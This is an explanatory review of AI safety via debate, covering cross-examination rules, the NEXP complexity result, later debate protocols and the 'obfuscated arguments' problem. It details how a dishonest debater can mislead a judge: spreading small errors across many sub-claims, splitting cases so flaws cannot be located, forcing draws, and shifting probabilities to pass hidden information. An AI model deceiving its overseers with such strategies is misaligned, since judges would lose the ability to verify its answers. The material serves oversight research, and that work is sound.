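The team could not save copies of its human debaters, so it needed rules that would give people roughly the same incentives. The first solution was good-faith backtracking. When a debater gets an unexpected answer to a cross-examination question, the debate returns to the round in which the opponent made the statement they were asked about. The opponent confirms how they will answer, and the two replay the debate from there. For example, the honest debater might have attacked the step to the overflow because they thought "displacement" referred to the ice, then learned that it includes the air. They can now go back and attack the premise instead, and the dishonest debater has to stick to the new meaning.

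The test is whether the opponent was surprised, which two people can establish more easily than whether someone has changed their mind. If a debate ends without any backtracking, both debaters were able to predict the answers to all the questions they wanted to use. This has the same effect as if both had committed to those answers at the start.

Backtracking only works if the debaters partly cooperate. A debater who expects to lose could keep sending the debate back so that it never ends, and in the worst case the number of replays grows exponentially. The debaters also have to tell each other what they mean, or they will constantly be surprised. In their 2020 instructions, Barnes and Christiano told debaters to discuss their intended answers in advance as much as possible. Barnes and colleagues thought it acceptable to rely on good faith because an AI system can be copied, so good faith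 only replaces a technical step that people cannot perform. The dishonest debater still tries to deceive the judge, and only has to be open with the opponent about what they mean by their words.

### The guessing game and its critics

The second proposal of 2019 relied less on good faith, but Barnes and colleagues had not tested it. It needs two teams of two. Ann debates Ben, and their partners, Alice and Bob, leave the room before the debate begins. Ann and Ben can write as many notes as they like about what they mean. Both of them can read the notes, but the judge cannot.

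If Ann thinks that Ben has adjusted an answer to fit what happened after his original statement, she can challenge him. Bob then reads the debate and the notes only up to the point that the question is about, and answers the same question. Alice reads the whole debate and sees both answers without knowing who gave which. If she correctly guesses which one is Bob's, her team wins the entire debate. Bob doesn't know what would be convenient later, so if Ben has been shifting his meaning, Ben's answer should suit the current dispute noticeably better than Bob's. If Ben has answered as he would have at the start, and his notes are clear, Alice should find it hard to tell the answers apart.

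Readers of the writeup soon found problems. One asked what would happen if Alice guessed wrong, or if the two answers were the same or differed only in style, and whether a team could make more than one challenge. The most serious objection was that a team risks too little by making a baseless challenge. Alice can guess at random and be right half the time, so even if a wrong guess loses the debate, a team should challenge as soon as it thinks its chance of convincing the judge has fallen below 50%. A dishonest team with a 10% chance of winning could raise it to 50% by falsely accusing an honest opponent.

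The same reader pointed out that a challenge also passes information to a partner. Alice reads the whole debate, while Bob sees only the early part. If identical answers cancelled the challenge, a team in trouble might issue one just to tell the partner which of two conflicting answers to support. Limiting each game to one challenge would not help much, because the dishonest team could use it early so that the honest team could not use it later.

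Another reader agreed that groundless challenges were a fatal flaw, and argued that they should have almost no chance of winning. This reader proposed restricting challenges to yes-or-no questions. Ben answers, Bob answers from Ben's notes up to the relevant point, and Ann wins if the answers differ. This removes the guessing that let a team win by luck. Alice isn't needed either, and since Bob is the only partner who has come in, Ben can still challenge Ann later. The reader noted that Ann could still ask something so obscure and irrelevant that even an honest Ben and Bob might well disagree.

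The first reader replied that Alice's guess had served a purpose. If one partner answers "dog" and the other "canine", a person can tell whether the difference matters. Yes-or-no questions remove the need for this comparison, but they catch fewer tricks. For example, Ben might be supposed to think of a word for Ann to guess, but switch to another word that fits all his previous answers whenever she gets close. If Bob has to state the word from Ben's notes, Ben's best strategy is to choose one word and write it down. But if Ann can only ask Bob whether there is a word in the notes, Ben can leave a note telling Bob to say yes.

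The reader also noticed that Ben and Bob could agree to answer yes to everything. One remedy would be to negate some of the questions at random, so that one partner is asked whether the animal is a dog and the other whether it is not a dog. The second reader replied that the answers also serve as material for the debate. If Ann suspects a team of always saying yes, she can phrase her question so that a yes supports her own argument. The second reader still conceded that there was "something weird here". One version of the game rewards baseless challenges and the other rewards obscure questions, and the discussion ended with no obvious way to avoid both problems.

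By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano had described a simpler team debate. When someone asks a cross-examination question, a teammate of the person under questioning reads the debate only as far as the original statement, then answers questions from later in the debate. Nobody has to guess who wrote what, and there is no separate way to win, so a team that asks a baseless question gets only an answer. This removes the main objection to the guessing game.

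But a teammate is a poorer substitute for a copy than the same person would be, because a teammate knows only what the debater wrote down and can't remember what the debater meant. An honest debater who had a precise meaning in mind but recorded it badly may therefore be held to a wrong answer. Barnes and Christiano wanted this pressure because it encourages debaters to write clear notes about how they would answer questions on each statement. Such notes are hard for a dishonest debater to write. If they fix one meaning for "the iceberg's displacement", the opponent knows which step to attack. If they leave the meaning open, the teammate has to pick one without knowing which the team will need.

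## How strong is the case that cross-examination works?

Barnes and colleagues expected cross-examination to work beyond the iceberg example because they had a proof about ideal debaters and because the rule seemed to help in the debates they ran. The proof is the stronger reason, but it depends on abilities that no real debater has.

### Why ordinary debate fails on a very large computation

The theoretical argument of Barnes and colleagues starts from the long computation whose memory is too large for the judge to read. The computation runs for 2ⁿ steps, and its state is the content of its memory at a given moment. The dishonest debater falsely claims that the computation ends in state C, and supports this by saying that it starts in state A and reaches state B halfway through. As in the debate about prime numbers, the two sides should keep halving the disputed stretch until a single step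 is left.

The first halving works, even though the dishonest debater can describe B only vaguely. Exactly one state follows from A after half the steps. Barnes and colleagues assume that exactly one state leads to C, which is true if the computer can also run backwards. Since C is wrong, these two states differ in at least one bit, and the honest debater can ask what that bit is in B. If it matches the state that follows from A, then B cannot lead to C, so the error is in the second half. If it matches the state that leads to C, the error is in the first half. (The writeup has the two halves the wrong way round here.)

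After two or more halvings, the states at both ends of the disputed stretch may also be vague. Suppose a state has a million bits and the judge can read a description of a thousand bits. On average, 2⁹⁹⁹⁰⁰⁰ different states share each description. Even if every question about one bit ruled out half of the remaining states, the honest debater would need about 999,000 questions to single one out. Until then, the dishonest debater can keep switching to a middle state that suits whichever half the honest debater is challenging.

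If the judge can read the whole transcript, ordinary debate cannot solve problems outside PSPACE, and better wording would not change that. A computer can work out who wins under perfect play by trying every possible continuation in turn, using only as much memory as the transcript takes up.

### How questions to an early copy narrow the dispute

With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy of the opponent from the start of the debate for any bit of the state at any point in the computation. The copy can only answer 0 or 1, so it gives one of these answers at least half the time. The more common answers make up a complete history of the computation, even if the dishonest debater never had one in mind. This history begins in the right state and ends in a wrong one, so it must contain a wrong step.

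If the honest debater knows the history, they can pick the half with the wrong step each time until only that step is left. A single step involves few enough bits for the judge to read. If the dishonest debater reports these bits as they appear in the history, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If they change a bit to hide the error, the honest debater can ask the early copy about that bit several times. Each answer is more likely than not to contradict the new claim, so a few repetitions will almost certainly expose the change.

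The same idea works for an exponentially long proof. The copies commit the yes debater to every bit of the proof, and the opponent looks for a place where the proof fails. This is how cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. The proof of this result is in a separate document, *Complexity theory of team games without secrets*. One reader found the writeup hard to follow and asked for a more formal statement in standard terms.

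### What the proof takes for granted

The honest debater needs unlimited computing power to find the wrong step among 2ⁿ. In July 2020, *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* ranked several methods of supervising AI by results of this kind and defined such a result. A method reaches a class of problems if a fast human judge has some strategy under which any system that plays perfectly gives the right answer to every problem in the class. The judge need not be able to check the answer. The post proves such results for several other methods but only links to the existing proof for cross-examination. An updated list in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* still placed debate with cross-examination in NEXP and ordinary debate in PSPACE.

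A commenter on the first of these posts argued that such results cannot show that a real system is safe, because the arguments for safety only cover perfect play and nobody can build a machine that plays perfectly on problems this hard. Another commenter replied that the complexity classes are an analogy. They describe how difficulty grows, so people with limited time can solve small cases of very hard problems but can't multiply a trillion numbers, which counts as easy. This commenter still found it useful to know what perfect play leads to, just as they would trust a training method more if it were proven to work with unlimited data and computing power. That seems a fair way to read the NEXP result, which shows that the rule closes one loophole in principle but gives little evidence of how well a physicist or a language model can use it.

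The honest debater also has to know what the copies would answer. Asking them would take too many questions, since a memory of a million bits would require a million questions for every moment of the computation. Barnes and colleagues instead assume that the debaters are copies of one AI system, so each knows everything the other knows. A reader objected that if two copies each have to solve a different puzzle and the faster one wins, each will work on its own puzzle and learn little about the other's, even if it is free to look. Another commenter replied that the debaters would share both the trained network and its activations, the intermediate results it produces while working on a particular input. The commenter was fairly uncertain about this, and even less certain that anything in this direction would work.

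Barnes gave the same explanation in her interview with Filan. People cannot share thoughts in this way, so the human debaters had to tell each other what they planned to answer. The human debates therefore could not test whether one debater can predict another.

### What might still go wrong

Barnes and colleagues suspected that debate with cross-examination has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side has a reason to change. Cross-examination encourages debaters to be unpredictable to their opponent but consistent with their own copies, which is difficult when the opponent is a copy too. As a simple case, they describe rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other. Teammates lose unless they both play the same move, and they can't agree on one without the other team knowing.

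If a team always plays rock, the other team can play paper. If the teammates each choose at random, they match only a third of the time. Whatever one team does, the other has a move that wins more often than it loses. The teams cannot both win more often than they lose, so at least one always has a reason to change. Barnes and colleagues feared that training AI systems on this kind of game could make them behave strangely or erratically. The human debates were unlikely to reveal this problem, because good-faith backtracking requires debaters to make their answers predictable.

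One reader worried that a teammate or copy answering in a debater's place might predict the rest of the debate and choose whichever answer would turn out to be convenient. The reader preferred that debaters ask as soon as they suspect an ambiguity and get a direct answer. Debaters might then have to abandon one line of attack and start another, which would take longer but seemed more secure to the reader.

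The proof also rules out evasion, because a bit has to be 0 or 1, whereas a person can always reply that the question makes no sense. Barnes and colleagues thought a dishonest strategy might defeat the rule, probably by combining evasion with inconsistency.

Barnes told Filan that she was just as worried about dishonest debaters forcing draws as about them winning, since debates that always end in a draw are useless. A debater could try to force a draw by delaying or confusing the debate, and cross-examination might provide new ways to do so. Barnes and colleagues planned to look for such strategies and change the rules to block them, but their writeup describes none that relies on cross-examination.

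### The evidence from debates

Barnes and colleagues describe how the rule worked in practice only by saying that it "seems promising in several practical examples" and seemed to help. They do not give the number of examples, and they published no controlled comparison of debates with and without the rule.

Their way of working made such a comparison unlikely. They had given up statistical comparisons and instead aimed for judges to be right more than 90% of the time, which was simpler and quicker to measure. They don't report whether debates with cross-examination reached this target. They were also changing several rules at once, so the structured rounds might have caused any improvement. Because they could not copy people, any benefit they saw came from a human substitute for the rule.

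In 2021, Barnes told Filan that cross-examination was the rule she was most pleased with, and that the team thought it had solved the ambiguity problem by changing the rules. Her account is some evidence that cross-examination works, because the team had spent months looking for ways debates fail. But without a record of the debates, others cannot tell how much of the improvement came from cross-examination.

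A convincing test would allow cross-examination in a random half of the debates, keep the other rules the same, and compare the judges' accuracy. No published experiment seems to have done this, with either people or AI systems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) mentions cross-examination and the NEXP result, but notes that early debate experiments focused on reading comprehension.

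In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, the nearest comparison, judges were no more accurate when they could ask the debaters questions, so *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) left such questions out. That lack of improvement is weak evidence against cross-examination, because the debaters knew everything that had happened in the debate when they answered.

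*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares full debates with a version that stops after the critic's opening statement, which shows how much the later speeches add to the first criticism. Carro and colleagues tried to prevent ambiguity before the debate began by giving each AI debater a specific statement to defend, one true and one false. They did this partly because two systems trained to be truthful might otherwise say the same thing in different words.

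Outside debate, *Cross-Examiner* (2025) tested ways of writing follow-up questions that expose inconsistencies in language models' explanations. Asking more questions gave more chances to find a contradiction but also to ask a bad question. An honest debater limited to 200 characters faces a similar difficulty. The study rated the quality of the questions but did not measure whether they helped a judge choose between two answers.

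### How later theory uses the idea

Theorists have studied cross-examination more than experimenters have, though often for purposes other than settling what a debater meant. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, it lets the judge skip most of the debate. One debater writes out a whole computation, the other points to a step they think is wrong, and the judge reads only the parts needed to check that step. Without cross-examination, the debaters have to find the disputed step by repeatedly halving the computation, and the judge's work grows with the amount of memory the computation uses.

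The same paper uses copies to make a fair random choice when human judgement, and therefore the next bit of a computation, is uncertain. It works like this:

1. The first debater states the probability that the next bit is 1.
2. Each debater asks an independent copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1.
3. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so that 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.3.
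4. The bit is 1 if the result is no larger than the stated probability, and 0 otherwise.

Neither debater can rig the result alone. As long as one of the numbers is truly random and independent of the other, so is the result. The copies cannot communicate, so neither can adjust its number to the other's. The researchers also checked a version of this theorem with Lean, a program for verifying proofs. That version takes its random numbers from outside the debate, so the verified proof does not cover this use of copies.

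*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) gives cross-examination yet another meaning. One debater carries out the judge's computation, and the other picks a single step for the judge to check. The number of places the judge must look at grows only with the logarithm of the computation's size, so doubling the size adds about one. The problems a judge can settle with so few checks form the class PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a short piece of advice that depends only on the length of the question. This method greatly reduces the judge's work, but it is not further evidence for the NEXP result or for the value of asking people what they meant.

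Even when cross-examination produces the right verdict, a debater can influence what else the judge learns. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* examines the protocol in which one debater states probabilities and the other can dispute them. Because the judge allows a small margin of error, the first debater can shift each probability slightly without losing. These shifts can convey information about a matter the judge never asked about, and the total amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper proposes checking several rounds together for persistent shifts, which restricts the strategy but makes more work for the judge and does not stop every hidden message.

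*Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists cross-examination among several versions of debate that are all insufficient in some way. A newer version, prover-estimator debate, drops the debaters' counterarguments. An open question in the agenda is whether a better protocol could bring back counterarguments, and possibly cross-examination, while avoiding arguments whose flaws neither debater can find.

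## What is the long computation problem?

Under the 2019 rules, if one debater makes an argument and the other cannot point to a flaw in it, the judge treats the argument as correct. Barnes and colleagues realised that a dishonest debater could exploit this by making a very large argument that is slightly wrong. The honest debater may be certain that the conclusion is false, and therefore that some step is wrong, but be unable to say which. The judge then accepts the false answer. The researchers called this the long computation problem.

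The rule makes sense as long as the opponent can find mistakes. In her interview with Filan, Barnes explained that a judge choosing which claim to examine would only be guessing, whereas the debaters know which line of attack will eventually expose a lie. Debate is supposed to let the judge benefit from that knowledge, but debaters who lack it also have to guess.

Barnes and colleagues describe the result as a forced draw. The honest debater may well have a sound argument that the opponent cannot refute. But if the honest debater can't refute the opponent's argument either, the judge has two unrefuted arguments for opposite answers.

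In the theory of Irving and colleagues, debaters have unlimited computing power and can always find a mistake, so the problem does not arise. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* later described this as an assumption that the honest side can simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. Barnes and colleagues expected real debaters to be limited, even if clever shortcuts let them solve some very hard problems. A shortcut can give an expert the right answer without showing where a long argument for the wrong answer fails.

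### The two pipes

The team encountered the problem in a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes, who was playing both debaters, believed that without friction or other energy losses, the water must squirt equally far from both pipes, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. Any correct argument for a different answer would therefore have to involve such losses.

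A similar puzzle in the University of Illinois' *Physics 101* helps to explain the energy argument. A bucket of water has two drains. One is a hole in the side at the bottom, and the other is a pipe that leaves the bucket near the top and bends down to the level of the hole. Water leaves both at the same speed, because the speed depends on the height at which the water meets the air. If both openings are one metre below the surface, that speed is about 4.4 metres per second without friction. A jet pointed upwards at this speed would rise one metre, back to the surface. A faster jet would rise higher and could keep turning a wheel as it fell back into the bucket, without an energy supply.

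The dishonest debater could nevertheless make the following argument.

1. Where a fluid flows faster, its pressure is lower, as long as its height stays the same. This is the Bernoulli principle.
2. The principle applies when no energy is lost.
3. Higher pressure makes water squirt further.
4. Applying the principle to the pipes suggests that the pressure is higher in one of them.
5. This suggests that water from that pipe squirts further.

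Barnes lists all five statements among the things she believed at the time, although the last two only report what the principle seems to suggest. Her other beliefs implied that the argument had to be wrong, because it leads to unequal jets without relying on friction, and the perpetual motion argument rules that out. But as the honest debater, she could not identify the flaw.

In the Illinois bucket, at least, the third step is the weak one, because it compares only the pressures and leaves out the energy that the water in the pipe has from its speed and height. Still water next to the hole has high pressure but no speed. Water flowing through the upper part of the pipe has lower pressure, but it is already moving and has further to fall. The total energy from pressure, speed and height is the same for both, and so are the speeds at the two openings.

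In a debate, the honest debater would have to choose one step to attack before finding out what is wrong with the argument, even though the flaw may seem easy to spot once someone has explained it. If they attacked the first or second step, they would deserve to lose the next round, which would be about a standard result in physics. The structured rules also allow an objection to the argument as a whole, but the honest debater would then have to show why true premises fail to support the conclusion, which they also don't know.

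This is only one debate, and a better physicist might have found the flaw in a minute. But it shows that even an argument of five short steps can cause the problem if it confuses both sides.

### Why not let the judge compare the two arguments?

A judge who compared the two arguments as a whole might have found the one about perpetual motion simpler and more convincing. The honest debater would then have won without finding any flaw. Barnes and colleagues considered this possibility but did not want to rely on it. They wanted a debate to depend on one very small claim, and thought this more likely to work in subjects the judge does not understand.

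Barnes gave Filan the example of a listener hearing two physicists discuss a problem that the listener doesn't understand at all. Each physicist says the other's argument has a flaw, and even a very careful listener has no good way of telling which alleged flaw to investigate. With the pipes, the judge would have to know that perpetual motion is impossible and that this outweighs an argument based on a well-known principle. Someone who knows both already understands much of the relevant physics. In a less familiar subject, a judge would probably have to go by how simple or confident an argument sounds, and a dishonest debater can imitate both qualities.

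However, once the debate narrows to a single step, the honest debater can make little use of their best reason for rejecting the Bernoulli argument. That reason comes from a separate argument about energy, which shows that the Bernoulli argument contains a mistake but not where the mistake is.

### A string that nobody can find

Barnes and colleagues describe the problem more formally in two ways. In the first, the debaters have to decide whether any binary string *x*, a sequence of zeros and ones, satisfies a condition *Q*. A string that does is called a witness, because showing it to the judge would settle the question.

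The honest debater has a sound argument that a witness exists, but the argument does not show which string it is. Such arguments are common in mathematics. For example, given any ten different whole numbers from 1 to 100, there are 1,023 ways to choose one or more of them. No choice adds up to more than 955, the sum of the numbers from 91 to 100, so at least two choices must have the same sum, but this argument doesn't show which. A computer can quickly find two such choices among ten numbers, but for some other problems the search would take far too long.

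The dishonest debater claims that no witness exists and splits this claim into cases:

- No string beginning with 0 satisfies *Q*.
- No string beginning with 1 satisfies *Q*.

At least one of these must be false. If there is only one witness, exactly one is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which and can only choose at random. The dishonest debater then splits the chosen case by the second digit, the honest debater chooses again, and so on until a single string is left for the judge to check.

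The honest debater finds the witness only by choosing correctly every time. The chance of this is about one in a million for strings of 20 digits and about one in 10³⁰ for strings of 100 digits. In almost every debate, the judge therefore checks a string that does not satisfy *Q*, as the dishonest debater said.

The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the witness is either. They only have to deny that it exists and divide the possibilities in a way that reveals nothing. Each step looks like the halving that exposes a lie in the debate about primes, except that nobody knows which half to choose.

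### A small error spread over a thousand intervals

The second version is about counting, and the dishonest debater has to work to hide the lie. The question is how many numbers in a large range have a certain property. The debaters can count exactly in intervals up to some size *C*. For larger intervals, they mostly have to rely on a heuristic that estimates the count. The estimate is right on average but can be too high or too low, and the typical error is smaller for smaller intervals. For a few large intervals, including the whole range, both debaters happen to know the exact count.

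Suppose the range consists of 1,024 intervals of size *C*, and both debaters know that 50,000 numbers have the property. The dishonest debater claims 50,008, which could decide a debate about whether the total exceeds 50,005. The dishonest debater must then say how many of the 50,008 are in each half of the range.

The heuristic gives 25,300 for the first half and 24,680 for the second, which add up to 49,980. This is 28 less than the claimed total, so the dishonest debater adds 14 to each estimate and claims 25,314 and 24,694. If the true counts are 25,310 and 24,690, each claim is too high by 4. In general, the two claims will not be off by the same amount, but on average this method splits the error in the claimed total equally between the halves.

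The honest debater knows that at least one of the two claims is wrong, because their sum is wrong. But they can check the claims only with the same heuristic, and an estimate of 25,300 is too rough to show that 25,314 is wrong when the correct figure is 25,310. They have to pick a half at random, and the dishonest debater repeats the procedure.

The dishonest debater benefits from spreading the error evenly. If they put all 8 extra numbers into one half each time, the excess would stay at 8 while the intervals became smaller and the heuristic more accurate, and the honest debater would eventually notice that the claim was too high. When the error is spread out, the excess in each interval shrinks along with the interval, so it is harder to notice.

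Counts have to be whole numbers, so the error cannot be halved indefinitely. After three halvings there are eight intervals, each with a count that is too high by 1. When the dishonest debater splits one of these, one half can have the correct count while the other is still too high by 1. The number of false counts therefore stays at eight while the number of intervals keeps doubling. The table shows how likely a random path is to reach a false count if the splits introduce no other errors.

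| Halvings | Intervals | False counts | Chance that a random path reaches one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| 5 | 32 | 8 | 25% |
| 7 | 128 | 8 | 6.25% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 8 | 0.78% |

After ten halvings, the debaters can count the remaining interval exactly. In more than 99% of debates, the dishonest debater's count for that interval is correct, so the honest debater has nothing left to object to, even though both know the total is wrong.

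The example depends on how accurate the heuristic is. It must be too rough to reveal an error of a few numbers in a large interval, or the honest debater would know which half to choose. But it must be accurate enough for small intervals that the dishonest debater's guesses don't add many new errors. Otherwise, there would be false counts throughout the range, and a random path would often hit one. Barnes and colleagues therefore say that the number of errors will be "approximately" the amount by which the total is off, depending on the heuristic's accuracy.

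### How many halvings are too many?

Both versions follow the same rule. Suppose an argument contains *k* errors at the lowest level, spread out as in the counting example, and the debate takes *n* halvings to get there. There are 2ⁿ claims at that level, so if 2ⁿ is at least *k*, the chance of reaching an error by choosing at random is

*k* / 2ⁿ.

With *k* errors, each halving after the first log₂ *k* cuts the honest debater's chance of finding one in half. Log₂ *k* is the power to which 2 must be raised to give *k*, so it is 3 for eight errors. The remaining seven of the ten halvings reduce the chance to 1 in 2⁷, or 1 in 128. A single witness corresponds to one error, and log₂ 1 is 0, so every halving cuts the chance in half. Barnes and colleagues conclude that if the number of halvings is much greater than log₂ of the number of errors, the honest debater will probably not find any.

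Large lies are therefore easier to catch than small ones. If the total in the counting example were too high by 1,024 and the error were spread evenly, every interval would be wrong by 1 and any path would expose it. The dishonest debater is safest when the false answer needs only a few mistakes in a very large argument. With 100 halvings, eight errors would be practically impossible to find by chance, and even with a billion errors, the chance of hitting one would be less than one in 10²⁰.

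This undermines the main reason for hoping that short debates could settle large questions. The hope was that a single path chosen by skilled opponents would be evidence about the whole argument. When the honest debater picks the path at random, a correct claim at the end of it is very weak evidence that the rest of the argument is correct. In the counting example, the count is correct in 1,016 of the 1,024 places where the path could end, so the judge would probably see a correct count and could wrongly conclude that the total was correct too.

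### Why cross-examination does not help

Cross-examination exposes what a dishonest debater is hiding or deliberately leaving open. In the counting example, the dishonest debater does neither. The claim that the first half contains 25,314 numbers is clear, and every copy of the debater will repeat it. If the honest debater asked which half contains the error, the dishonest debater could truthfully answer, "I don't know."

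The honest debater could also ask copies of the opponent for the count in every one of the 1,024 small intervals. The answers would commit the opponent to a complete argument, but the honest debater would still have to find the mistake in it. Since both debaters can count intervals of this size, the honest debater could check every answer and then steer the debate to a false one. This works only while the argument is short enough for the honest debater to check in full. With 2¹⁰⁰ intervals, neither debater could check more than a tiny fraction. The NEXP proof avoids this difficulty only because it gives the honest debater unlimited computing power.

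The two-pipes debate illustrates the problem well because Barnes played both sides. When two people debate, the honest debater might fail because they don't know what the opponent means or plans to say. As the honest debater, Barnes knew everything the dishonest one knew, which is what the theory of cross-examination assumes about two copies of an AI system. She still could not find the flaw, and asking the opponent more questions would only have given her answers she already had.

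The team had dealt with earlier faults by changing the rules, but Barnes later told Filan that this one required a completely different approach. In 2019, it was unclear whether dishonest debaters would only occasionally come across such arguments or could construct them at will. Barnes and Christiano pursued this question in 2020 and called these arguments "obfuscated arguments".

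## What did the 2020 experiments show about long arguments with hidden flaws?

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an argument like the one about the two pipes for every physics question the team had been studying. They had no remedy, and thought the problem might seriously limit the size of the arguments that debate can verify.

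Barnes and Christiano were the main researchers. William Saunders built the web interface for the debates, and Joe Collman helped develop the structured rules. Mark Xu, Chris Painter, Mihnea Maftei and Ronny Fernandez took part in many debates and helped think through the problems, and the team also hired contractors. They tested the 2018 proposal with human debaters and with human judges they had screened. Their fixes to the rules did not stop obfuscated arguments.

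Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that debate might, in theory, fail where the best play takes more computing power than the debaters have. Barnes and Christiano then observed that dishonest debaters could often create this problem in ordinary human debates, and that the result was hard to tell apart from honest play. They took this as a sign that fairly general dishonest strategies might exist, rather than ones limited to a few awkward questions.

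### Two arguments that look alike to a judge

Both debaters know that the conclusion of an obfuscated argument is false. A few wrong steps make the argument invalid, but it has so many steps that any simple search will probably miss the wrong ones. Neither debater knows which steps are wrong, so the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

This is a problem largely because honest arguments can look the same. An honest argument can also be long and depend on every one of its steps. A dishonest opponent can then claim that it must contain a mistake somewhere, and that nobody can be expected to find it.

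| | Honest argument | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| What both debaters know | The conclusion is true | The conclusion is false |
| What its author tells the judge | A flaw is unlikely enough to trust the argument | The same |
| What the opponent tells the judge | It probably contains a flaw, but I can't say where | The same |
| What the judge finds on checking one step | The step is correct | The step is almost always correct |

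A judge learns very little by checking a few steps. Suppose an obfuscated argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. If the judge checks ten at random, all ten will be correct 99% of the time. A judge who was 50% confident that the argument was sound should then be about 50.3% confident. The judge would have to check 500 steps to have an even chance of finding the mistake.

The honest debater's one other option is to convince the judge that a competent opponent would have found any flaw in the honest argument. The opponent's failure to name one would then be strong evidence for the argument. Barnes and Christiano therefore add to their definition the condition that the honest debater can't convince the judge of this. The claim may be untrue, or the honest debater may not know whether it is true. The honest debater may also know it from long experience with similar problems, which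 is hard to convey in a debate.

### The argument trees

Barnes and Christiano published dishonest argument trees for three puzzles, about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each node of a tree is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer. The dishonest answer should follow from the dishonest answers to the smaller questions below it. In one tree, for example, answering "yes" to the first two smaller questions should imply that the answer to the puzzle is "It speeds up". The argument fails if a node's dishonest answer does not follow from the ones below it, or if a dishonest answer is obviously worse than the honest one.

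The researchers saw no easy way to find the mistakes in these trees other than looking at every node. At all the early splits, it was unclear which half contained the mistake. One reader of the update noticed that the honest debater's knowledge seemed to help little with the ball puzzle. The honest debater had doubted every part of the argument equally, like someone who knew only that the conclusion was false.

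For comparison, Barnes and Christiano drew parts of two honest trees. Each had around 30 nodes with less than half of the argument worked out. In the largest disagreement at the leaves, one debater gave a claim a probability of about 100% and the other about 96%.

A difference of four percentage points matters because small doubts about each claim compound. If an argument depends on 30 independent claims and each has a 96% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 29%. If each has a 99.9% chance, the chance that all are true is about 97%. The dishonest debater can therefore accept each claim as very likely and still argue that the argument as a whole is probably wrong.

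A judge often has to be at least 99% confident to decide for the honest debater at such a leaf, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask. The logarithmic score in their rules gives a similar figure. If the honest debater gives a claim a 99.9% chance of being true and the dishonest debater gives it 96%, the honest answer scores better on average only if the claim is more than about 98.9% likely to be true. A judge who has just learned what displacement is, and is 95% sure of a true claim about it, would therefore prefer the dishonest answer.

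The honest tree about the three icebergs had more than 20 nodes and had reached a leaf in only one branch. Its author expected the honest side to lose if the judge had to rule on one of the nodes, partly because they had not thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations could support it. The honest debater would have had to rebuild that part around all the forces on the iceberg (gravity and buoyancy in both water and air). So an expert who knew the right answer and could prepare in advance still had trouble writing an argument that a lay judge would accept at every point.

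Debaters also used similar arguments in free-text debates, so the structured rules did not cause them. It was less clear how much these arguments helped there, because dishonest debaters had many other tricks available.

The update does not report how many debates the team held or how often obfuscated arguments misled a judge. Barnes told Filan a few months later that the team had come up with a number of these arguments, "eyeballed them", and concluded that people could become good at making them with practice. She did not think this should necessarily convince others, and called it "really not very solid", though she remained pessimistic. The trees are good evidence that such arguments exist for a few physics puzzles, but not of how often a judge would believe one.

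### A factor that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano use the number RSA-2048 to show why the honest debater cannot simply attack the right step. RSA-2048 has 617 digits and is the product of two large prime numbers, which are extremely hard to find. The debate is about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself.

The honest debater says that it does. Fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, and the honest debater applies one of these and proves in two steps that the test is reliable:

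1. A certain lemma is true.
2. If the lemma is true, the test is always right when it says that a number is not prime.

The dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 has no such factors. If it had any, the smaller one would have to lie below the square root of the number. The dishonest debater picks a value *X* in this range and makes two claims:

1. There is no prime factor below *X*.
2. There is no prime factor between *X* and the square root.

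(Barnes and Christiano's second claim covers everything above *X*. That makes the lie too easy to catch, because one factor always lies below the square root and the other above it, so the honest debater can tell from *X* alone that one of the claims is false.)

The dishonest debater chooses *X* so that the smaller factor seems equally likely to be on either side. The honest debater knows that one of the two claims is false but not which one. Anyone who could always tell could factor the number, because each correct choice narrows the range and about a thousand in a row would single out the factor. Objecting to the false claim every time is therefore as hard as factoring, a problem whose difficulty people rely on to keep messages secret.

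The dishonest debater can copy the honest debater's reply by saying that one of the two steps in the proof about the test must be wrong, but that they can't tell which. A debate about either argument ends at a statement that one side calls correct and the other calls very probably correct. That statement is always correct in the honest argument, and in the dishonest one it is false only in the very rare case that the debate has reached the actual factor.

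Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would cause trouble in practice. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater could probably convince the judge that checking a proof about a test is much easier than factoring a huge number. The judge could then treat the opponent's failure to find a mistake in the proof as good evidence that there is none, and give little weight to the honest debater's failure to name a factor. Barnes also told Filan that the proof is not very long, and one reader of the update asked why the judge couldn't just check every step.

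Judges could learn to distrust obfuscated arguments if they all looked like this, but the researchers thought that the physics trees were harder to recognise. They also point out that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years. Spotting a suspicious argument also depends on how well someone knows the subject, and debate is designed for judges who don't know it well. Barnes said that in a debate about mechanics she might find it suspicious if someone avoided a simple argument about energy, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like.

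### One false claim among 1,024

In the factoring example, the lie is hard to find because a known mathematical problem is hard. Barnes and Christiano's second illustration uses only elementary logic to show that a false conclusion can rest on an argument in which every inference is valid and exactly one of many claims is false.

Suppose a debater has to defend a false statement *F*. They pick another statement *A*, which neither debater can judge and which has a 50% chance of being true, and make two claims:

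- *A* is true.
- If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

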